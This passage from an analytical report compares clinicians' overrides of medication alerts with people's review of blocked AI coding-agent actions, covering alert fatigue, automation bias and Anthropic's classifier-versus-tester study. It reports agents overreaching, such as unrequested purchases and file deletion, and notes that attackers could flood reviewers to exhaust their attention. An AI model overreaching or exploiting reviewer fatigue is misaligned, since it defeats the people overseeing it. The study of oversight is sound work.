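The researchers then checked the charts for the 338 appropriate overrides and found that in 214 of them, the prescriber had done what their answer implied. If only those overrides count as appropriate, the share falls from 68% to 43%. The first figure mostly measures whether the drugs can reasonably go together, while the second measures whether the prescriber handled the risk.

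### Whether wrong overrides lead to harm

If the experts' verdicts are sound, patients should do worse after overrides the experts considered wrong. Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review looked at harm. The Boston intensive care study from 2016–2017 gives the most informative evidence on whether harm is linked to the verdicts. Clinicians there overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, searched the charts for adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medication). They found 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

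A sixfold difference is good evidence that the pharmacists' judgments reflected real risk, but weaker evidence about how much harm the overrides caused. The reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definite. The most common event, in 36 cases, was a lengthened QT interval on a heart tracing, which signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. Doctors may also take bigger risks with sicker patients. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and a score of organ failure, but they could show only an association.

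The published totals also imply that roughly 40 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because appropriate overrides were much more common. A doctor can be right to override an alert about a heart rhythm risk because the patient needs the drug, and the patient may still develop the problem. Similarly, a reviewer who released a blocked agent action after a sensible check may have made the right decision even if the action went wrong.

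### The reasons clinicians record

Many systems let prescribers record why they are overriding an alert, and some require it. These reasons should show what people know that the software doesn't. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports the reasons given at ten US sites. Prescribers there overrode 2.8 million interaction alerts in 2016 and chose a reason from a list for 2 million of them. The table shows the most relevant reasons.

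| Recorded reason | Share of reasons | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Mostly a promise |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | A judgement about the alert |
| Benefit outweighs risk, or no good alternative | 18% | A judgement about the treatment |
| Patient tolerated it previously | 6% | A fact about the patient |
| Dose adjusted | 5% | A fact if already done, otherwise a promise |
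| Someone else is responsible | 3% | A deferral |
| Error in data | 0.1% | A fact about the record |

Only a small minority of the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are clear statements of fact. These are the reasons most similar to the new evidence that can justify releasing a blocked action.

An override reason needs checking even when it states a fact. In 63 of 78 cases (81%), Slight and colleagues accepted the claim that the patient had already tolerated the drug combination. Cho and colleagues upheld overrides with a similar reason in only 58 of 180 cases (32%), but they used a different test. Slight and colleagues checked whether five half-lives of the newer drug had passed, which is roughly how long a drug takes to reach a steady level in the body. Cho and colleagues looked for stable kidney function over the previous six months, because a dose that was safe last year may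 be too high if the kidneys have since got worse. They found little evidence either way in some charts. A user who releases a blocked command because it worked last week is relying on the same kind of fact, which is good evidence only if nothing relevant has changed since then.

Clinicians rarely cite wrong data in the record as a reason for overriding interaction alerts, but it is a real problem in allergy alerts. Rehr and colleagues found a patient whose severe reaction to seafood had been recorded as an iodine allergy, which then triggered an alert for amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. They judged 40 of the 48 allergy overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" appropriate, yet clinicians corrected only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care. Where the record wasn't corrected, the next doctor to order the drug would presumably have got the same alert.

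Prescribers most often justify an override by promising to do something, such as monitor the patient, but they often broke these promises. Slight and colleagues checked 121 cases where the prescriber had promised monitoring and the drug pair had passed the first screen. They allowed a reasonable time to order the right test, such as two weeks for a digoxin level or twelve weeks for creatine kinase, a sign of muscle damage. Prescribers ordered the test in time in only 43 cases (35.5%). Those who said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

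Prescribers who promise to monitor a patient can easily forget if they have to order the monitoring separately. At nine of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied, prescribers could not order it from the alert itself and had to remember to do so after the alert had gone. The tenth site allowed ordering from the alert for only a few interactions.

Newer studies suggest that clinicians still often promise further action when they override an alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that "will monitor" and "will adjust the dose" made up 60% of override reasons at a Saudi hospital. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease to US primary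 care doctors. In 661 of 742 overrides, the doctors promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose.

A promise to check afterwards is even less useful when an agent's action takes effect at once. A blood test two weeks after a prescription may catch a problem in time to stop the drug. But if a user releases a blocked command to delete a job, planning to check who owns it afterwards, the job will already be gone when they learn it was a colleague's.

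Some of the reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts do not explain the override. In the Saudi data that Alsaidan and colleagues analysed, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The most common reason was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert, and the second was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Of the reasons that clinicians typed themselves, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". Wright and colleagues counted almost 85,000 reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". These appeared because many sites used one list of reasons for every kind of alert. Other prescribers chose to "defer to pharmacist", though the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist.

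*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, an analysis of six US veterans' medical centres, rated only 20% of the reasons for overriding critical alerts as useful to the pharmacist checking the order. Pharmacists themselves left a written explanation for only 1.2% of the drug interaction alerts they overrode, according to *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts* (2026).

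But a prescriber who records no reason may still have one. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 overrides marked "other" without an explanation, and 47 of the patients had previously had both drugs together. An organisation that judged its reviewers of agent actions by their written reasons would probably accept empty promises and mark down people who had checked but didn't write it down.

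### Why the override rate is not an error rate

Hospitals can count overrides automatically, so the override rate is the figure that most studies report. It mixes right and wrong overrides. The number of wrong overrides per 100 alerts is the number of overrides multiplied by the share that were inappropriate. In the Boston intensive care study, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and 12.5% of those overrides were inappropriate, which gives about 12 wrong overrides per 100 alerts. They overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but 86% of those overrides were inappropriate, which gives about 2. The alerts with by far the worst record on appropriateness produced far fewer wrong overrides. (The calculation is rough because the pharmacists reviewed only selected alerts.)

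The override rate also depends on how the software presents an alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54%, and reminders 1%. The more forceful alerts were generally meant for more serious problems, so presentation explains only part of the difference.

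Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. In the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, doctors overrode 60% of the alerts and put off another 15% until the next visit. Yet they ordered treatment in line with the recommendation for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who saw no alerts. Many apparently dismissed the alert and then followed its recommendation outside the alert window.

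### The alerts that doctors accept

The review's appropriateness figures cover only overrides. A doctor who drops a useful drug because of a mistaken alert makes the same error as a reviewer who upholds a mistaken block on an AI agent's action, but the log records the alert as a success and no one checks the decision.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied how doctors responded to medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no answer. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, then sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 that were not. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the charts to judge whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether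 the doctor responded appropriately.

The log undercounted overrides. Doctors often removed an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours, which the researchers counted as an override. By that definition, doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. Guardrail logs could be wrong in the same way. If a user leaves a block in place and then runs the command by hand, the log shows a denial even though the action happened.

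After six undecidable cases are set aside, the results are:

| | Doctor changed the order | Doctor kept the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert was relevant | 13 | 15 |
| Alert was not relevant | 8 | 340 |

An ordinary audit would cover only the overrides (right-hand column), and 340 of those 355 (96%) were appropriate. It would not show that 8 of the 21 changes were wrong (left-hand column), or that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts that mattered (top row).

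The doctors responded well in 353 of the 376 decidable cases, or 94%. Overriding every alert unread would have been right in 348 cases, or 93%, so overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether the doctors paid attention. However, they changed the order after 46% of relevant alerts and only 2% of irrelevant ones, so they were telling the two apart to some extent.

How good that is depends on how much worse a wrong override is than a wrong change. Turan assumed a ratio of 50 for agent actions. At that ratio, if each wrong change counts as one unit of harm, the doctors' 15 wrong overrides and 8 wrong changes would total 758 units. Overriding every alert would total 1,400, and obeying every alert would total 348. A ratio of 50 is probably far too high for a typical dose alert, but where it does apply, reviewers could be right 94% of the time and still do more harm than a rule of never releasing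 anything.

The exact numbers from Seoul may be unreliable, because the eight wrong changes are a small sample and the researchers deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override. The reviewers also agreed much less than in the other studies, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded well. The alerts didn't collect reasons, so the reviewers had less information. Judging both sides may also be harder, and the high kappas elsewhere may depend partly on narrower questions.

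Clinicians can also accept an alert by mistake. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, interviewed prescribers at a London hospital where one alert blocked each new drug until the prescriber completed a risk assessment or selected an override. One prescriber described entering many drugs and forgetting to select the override for one of them, potassium. Nobody had decided against the potassium, and the prescriber learned it was missing only when a colleague asked why it had not been prescribed. A user of Claude Code's auto mode can lose a wanted action in the same way, and a missing step in a long task may be harder to notice than a missing drug.

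Doctors can also accept an alert's recommendation by mistake. In a study by Samal and colleagues, the alerts came with the recommended orders already ticked, and in four cases the doctor seems to have signed for a drug unintentionally. The patients noticed, and one wrote to ask why a blood pressure drug they had never taken was on their medication list.

### Judging after the event

Chart reviewers have more time than the prescriber had, and they sometimes know what happened next. Slight and colleagues read each chart from the date of the alert onwards because they had to check whether the promised monitoring took place. In the Boston intensive care study, the people looking for harm did not know which overrides the pharmacists had judged appropriate, but the researchers do not describe hiding the outcomes from the pharmacists. Knowing that a patient came to harm could make an override look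 worse than it did at the time. Reviewers also miss what the prescriber knew but never wrote down, which would make good overrides look unjustified.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* evaluated alerts at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions from 2019 to 2021. As part of their work, hospital pharmacists reviewed overrides while the orders were still active, and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. That is far below the 32% of interaction overrides that Slight and colleagues judged inappropriate, though the hospitals and alerts were different. About half the alerts at the teaching hospital came from a single combination of two blood thinners. Pharmacists on duty also have to decide whether an order is worth a call to the doctor, which is a stricter test than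 a written criterion.

The pharmacists are one reason a wrong override in a hospital often does no harm. Prescribers accepted 79% of their recommendations, and in the Boston study a third of the overrides never led to a dose of the drug. Agent users have less protection, although Codex comes closer to the hospital arrangement by reviewing a released action a second time.

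## How repeated requests reduce attention

People who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, often stop giving them much attention. Hospital researchers call this alert fatigue. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when users of coding agents click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. The remedy depends on why attention drops, which neither term explains.

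One possible cause is overload. A person with too much to read and do gives each alert less thought, including the important ones, and would do better with less work or fewer alerts. Another is habituation, a weakening response to something a person has seen many times. It can set in even when the person has plenty of time, and a rest or a change in the alert's appearance should partly reverse it. People may also reasonably judge that most alerts are useless and dismiss them on purpose, as the students in the alarm experiments did when only 10% of their alarms were true. In that case, only better alerts would change their behaviour.

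A high override rate fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out whether responses change with workload, the number of repeats or alert quality.

### Evidence from medical alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and habituation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The reminders are more informative, because the acceptance rate for drug alerts was already so close to zero that it couldn't fall much further.

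Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders, which counts against overload from the amount of work. But for each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (a relative drop, for example from 20% to 14%). Ancker and colleagues take this as a sign of overload from complex work. However, accepting 20% of three reminders means acting on 0.6 per appointment, and accepting 14% of four means acting on 0.56, which is nearly the same. Clinicians may have read every reminder but had time to act on only a limited number.

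About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every additional five percentage points in this share. Clinicians may have become habituated to the reminders, or they may have had good reason to stick to their earlier decisions, since a clinician who decided that a patient didn't need a test usually has little reason to decide otherwise a month later. Clinicians overrode repeats 88% of the time if they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

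To test habituation separately, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one reminder showed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The test was weak, however, because the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same format, so a new one may have looked like an old one from its first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of a different kind of alert, which asked doctors to recruit patients for research. The response rate in that trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

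Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, tested whether physicians who saw more alerts overrode a larger share of them, as would be expected if alert fatigue were causing overrides. Over four days in a large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians saw 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and overrode 93% of them. Bryant and colleagues found no significant link between the number of alerts a physician saw and the share overridden (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41), and concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute.

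The physicians saw an average of only 1.3 of these alerts a day, which seems too few to overload anyone. A low opinion of the alerts is the more obvious explanation for the high override rate. The result is much weaker evidence about people who see 50 alerts a day. With an override rate of 93%, there was also little room for physicians who saw more alerts to override a larger share of them. And the correlation was probably calculated from few data points. Across 461 physicians, an R² of 0.03 would have been statistically significant, and a p of 0.41 implies a sample of roughly 25. Perhaps the researchers grouped physicians by the number of alerts they saw.

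Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received 20 or fewer overrode 70%. But 21 alerts in three years is about one every seven weeks, so fatigue from the kidney alerts themselves is unlikely, although the prescribers received many other alerts as well. Those who saw more kidney alerts may have treated more patients with kidney disease and known the drugs better. The prescribers who overrode most often were also right nearly as often as their colleagues.

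In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said staff didn't rely on their record system's alerts because the alerts weren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Other participants quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied also usually appeared at that moment, so poor timing may explain some of their low acceptance.

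The medical evidence is mostly better explained by clinicians thinking the alerts are useless than by their being too tired to read them. But these researchers counted clicks and did not measure attention. Someone who has rightly concluded that most alerts are useless may stop reading them, and will then miss any that matter.

### Habituation to security warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment that comes closer to isolating habituation. Each weekday for three weeks, students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card,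 and used a quiz to check that they knew the four. Students who reviewed too many such apps risked losing their course credit.

Over the three weeks of the experiment, the 102 students who stayed in it went from rejecting 87% of risky apps to rejecting 64%, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. They also had no good reason to think the warnings were useless, since more than a third listed a risky permission.

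For about half of the students, the warning always looked the same apart from the list of permissions. For the others, its colours, symbols and animations kept changing. Rejections fell from 87% to 55% with the unchanging warning, and from 87% to 76% with the varied one. Both groups saw the same kinds of permission and faced no consequences for ignoring the warnings, so the gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall in the group with varied warnings could have other causes. The apps were safe, so students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule.

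At the end of the study, the students still rated the risky permissions as very concerning (6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for the safe ones), but they had become less likely to act on that concern when the permissions appeared in a familiar box. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that they would reject a risky app, though that estimate is imprecise.

Brain imaging suggests that attention to repeated warnings starts to fall within six viewings. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned 22 people while they looked at security warnings and ordinary software screens, each shown six times. Activity in visual areas of the brain kept falling through all six viewings. In nearly every area, screens shown only once drew a stronger response than the last showing of the repeated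 images, so general tiredness doesn't explain the decline. Activity associated with mind-wandering increased. Participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so these results concern attention and don't show whether people make worse decisions.

Permission prompts in coding agents resemble the unchanging warning in the app store, because only the command inside the box changes. A developer may also see as many prompts in an hour as the students saw warnings in a week or more. Blocks are much rarer, which should slow habituation to them. But people may carry the habit over from one kind of message to another, a possibility that Kirwan and colleagues raise for harmless notifications and security warnings and leave for future research. This could matter a great deal for a user who has approved hundreds of routine prompts before a block leads to another one.

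### Anthropic's test of manual approval

The largest experiment on people approving agent actions comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did not run the dangerous command.)

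The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
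| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers' refusals would have added almost nothing to the classifier's blocks. If either had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least likely to catch the commands it missed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

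A reviewer of blocked actions sees only the commands in the top row of the table. If reviewers could release any blocked command and were as careless as these testers, they would release 800 of the 937 correctly blocked commands (85%), and the combined system would stop only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous ones. Real reviewers should do better, because the testers saw ordinary prompts with no sign that the command had been judged risky. Nobody has published a version of this experiment in which people know that a guardrail blocked the command.

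Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could tiredness, or a reasonable inference from dozens of harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Those who did reach 50 may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

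Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can explain only about 12 percentage points of the problem. Many testers may have arrived with habits formed in their own work, and some may not have understood the commands. Others may have had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and a deleted file wouldn't affect them. A paid tester who wants to finish the session loses time by reading each prompt and gains nothing by catching a bad one.

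The experiment's published results also don't include how often testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as these testers did. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. The people and tasks were different, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

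The choice of commands also favoured the classifier. An automated check should catch a command whose text is clearly dangerous, and recognising that danger takes little of the knowledge that a user has and a classifier lacks. In the "cancel my job" example, the command looks ordinary, and the danger depends on which job the user meant and who owns it. The experiment tests whether people notice an obvious danger, but it gives little information about how well they would judge an ambiguous action they had stopped to examine.

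Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test and used the result to justify changing its default. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, accepted that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions. An independent repeat of the tester study would be just as useful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still block more commands like these than people would, but the human figure could be very different for people working on their own code.

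### People who do pay attention

People caught far more in an experiment with shorter sessions and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They were therefore about ten times as likely to block an overreaching action as a necessary one.

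Participants spent about eight seconds on each action. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants quickly had reason to look for it. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so they had no time to get used to the prompts.

Approval rates varied sensibly with the action. When asked about every action, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because the task called for neither, but a participant might have been happy with the phone call. Some of these approvals were therefore closer to consent than to a failure to notice danger.

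In a second group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten to people, including all seven cases of overreach. Although most of their prompts deserved a denial, these participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful, perhaps because 18 prompts had not tired the first group. Reducing the number of requests can restore attention lost to repetition, but it can't help a reviewer who doesn't see why an action is a problem.

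### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show this, because careful users would also approve nearly everything when nearly all actions are harmless. Users presumably reject many actions because they want the agent to do something else.

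Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. The same people who approve nearly every command are evidently still paying attention to the agent in other situations. A plan comes before the work starts, describes in ordinary language something the user has an opinion about, and appears much less often than a request to run a command. Users may also reject a plan just to refine it. The contrast suggests that people look more carefully when their answer is likely to change something, though it doesn't show how much each of these differences matters.

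For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely people checked requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving requests out of fatigue. If an agent stops asking about an action after the user has approved it 20 times, it could be permanently allowing something the user approved without paying attention.

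In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions to run without asking. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which were among those 80, the prompt had shown a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

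Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence from real work supports the tester study, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

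### When more review makes an agent less safe

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more actions to a person could let more harmful ones through. Turan works this out in a model where a guardrail scores each action for risk, runs the low-scoring ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

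r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before they begin to tire. After that, their reliability falls by a fixed amount, the slope, with each review until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

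Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand and a language model had scored for risk. If the guardrail sends too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The safest policy lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through |
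| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 64% (the safest policy) | 42% |
| 25 | 100% | 57% |

When the reviewer has to check all 125 actions, their attention is at its minimum for roughly the last 60, and at that level four out of five dangerous actions get through. Leaving out the actions that the guardrail rates least risky saves attention for the others.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The finding that reviewing everything is less safe follows from that assumption and from the slope and minimum Turan chose, so it isn't evidence that reviewers become less reliable as their load grows. Turan also chose many hard cases, and two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a category that included actions that only needed approval. In ordinary work nearly all actions are harmless, so the best share to review would probably be much smaller.

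The available evidence suggests a different curve from the one in Turan's model. Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and the people in Yan's experiment caught about 60% of overreach. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, asking less often would preserve little attention, and it would be more useful to find out why they miss the other 83%. The model also leaves out recovery, although Vance and colleagues found that a day's rest partly restored people's response to warnings. Every review in the model is equally tiring, while the evidence from clinics suggests that repeated and irrelevant alerts are the main problem.

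Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are dangerous. He had a language model label the 125 actions as three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Some disagreement was inevitable because Turan designed the reviewers to have different attitudes to risk, so 0.52 doesn't estimate how often real people would agree. The disagreement still shows that some of the "dangerous" actions that got through in his model might have been acceptable to a reasonable reviewer.

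If reviewers do tire in this way, an attacker could also take advantage of it by deliberately flooding them with requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that there is also a slower decline, which a night's sleep would not reverse. People who leave work to an AI system for a long time get less practice at the reasoning they need to supervise it, and may lose track of what the system is doing. The paper bases this argument on earlier research, much of it about other uses of AI, and does not report a new experiment on people who approve agent actions. Its recommendations include rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

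This slower decline may matter more than tiredness for blocked actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, only three blocked ones reached the user. Three requests are too few to tire anyone, but a developer who sees so few may have gone weeks without reading a shell command closely when the next request arrives.

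## Deferring to the guardrail when it is wrong

A developer who is out of practice at reading shell commands may stop judging blocks and let every one stand. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's verdict, or on the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

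A coding agent's user who keeps a mistaken block makes an error of commission, even if they do nothing, because they have accepted a wrong verdict. For example, if the guardrail stops the agent from deleting the user's own job, the user might read "Blocked by classifier", conclude that the job must belong to someone else, and leave it running. The user would make an error of omission if they assumed a deletion was safe because the guardrail allowed it, without checking which job the agent had picked.

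Releasing a harmful action is neither of these, because the user has overruled the guardrail. They may still be deferring to a machine, though, since the agent proposed the action and wrote the description of it.

### Wrong instructions beside accurate gauges

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that separated the two errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in a simple flight simulator. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over 100 events,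 the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. A reviewer who says a guardrail is often wrong may therefore still go along with it. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

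Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Following a fairly reliable system can be a good policy on average, and the students went wrong only where checking a gauge would have worked better. A user deciding about a blocked command rarely has evidence as accurate or as easy to check as those gauges.

Professional pilots made the same mistake in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire to check. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

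Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no measurable difference to either error. Students who learned about the two errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

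The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a colleague with no other task. But it does give reason to doubt that having a second person sign off on each blocked action would help much if both people start from the same verdict. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias. On this evidence, knowing about the bias helps people reject wrong advice but does little to help them notice what a system has missed.

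### False alerts about safe drugs

A false medication alert is a closer match for a mistaken block, because obeying it means leaving out a drug that the patient needs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, with instructions to leave out any drug that was clearly dangerous for the patient. Every patient's list included one such drug.

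The software gave no alerts for three patients and correctly flagged the dangerous drug for another three. For the other three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a standard drug reference, which each alert linked to. If the two disagreed, the students were to trust the reference.

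| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Incorrect | 78% | 64% |

The last column gives the errors of commission. Without alerts, students left out a safe drug for only 7% of patients, so most of the 64% came from the false alert rather than from ignorance of the drugs.

The rise in missed dangers from 49% to 78% is harder to interpret. Whenever the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, it also gave a false alert about another one. Students who had dealt with the false alert may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. A mistaken block on one command could similarly distract someone supervising an agent from a harmful command that the guardrail has just allowed.

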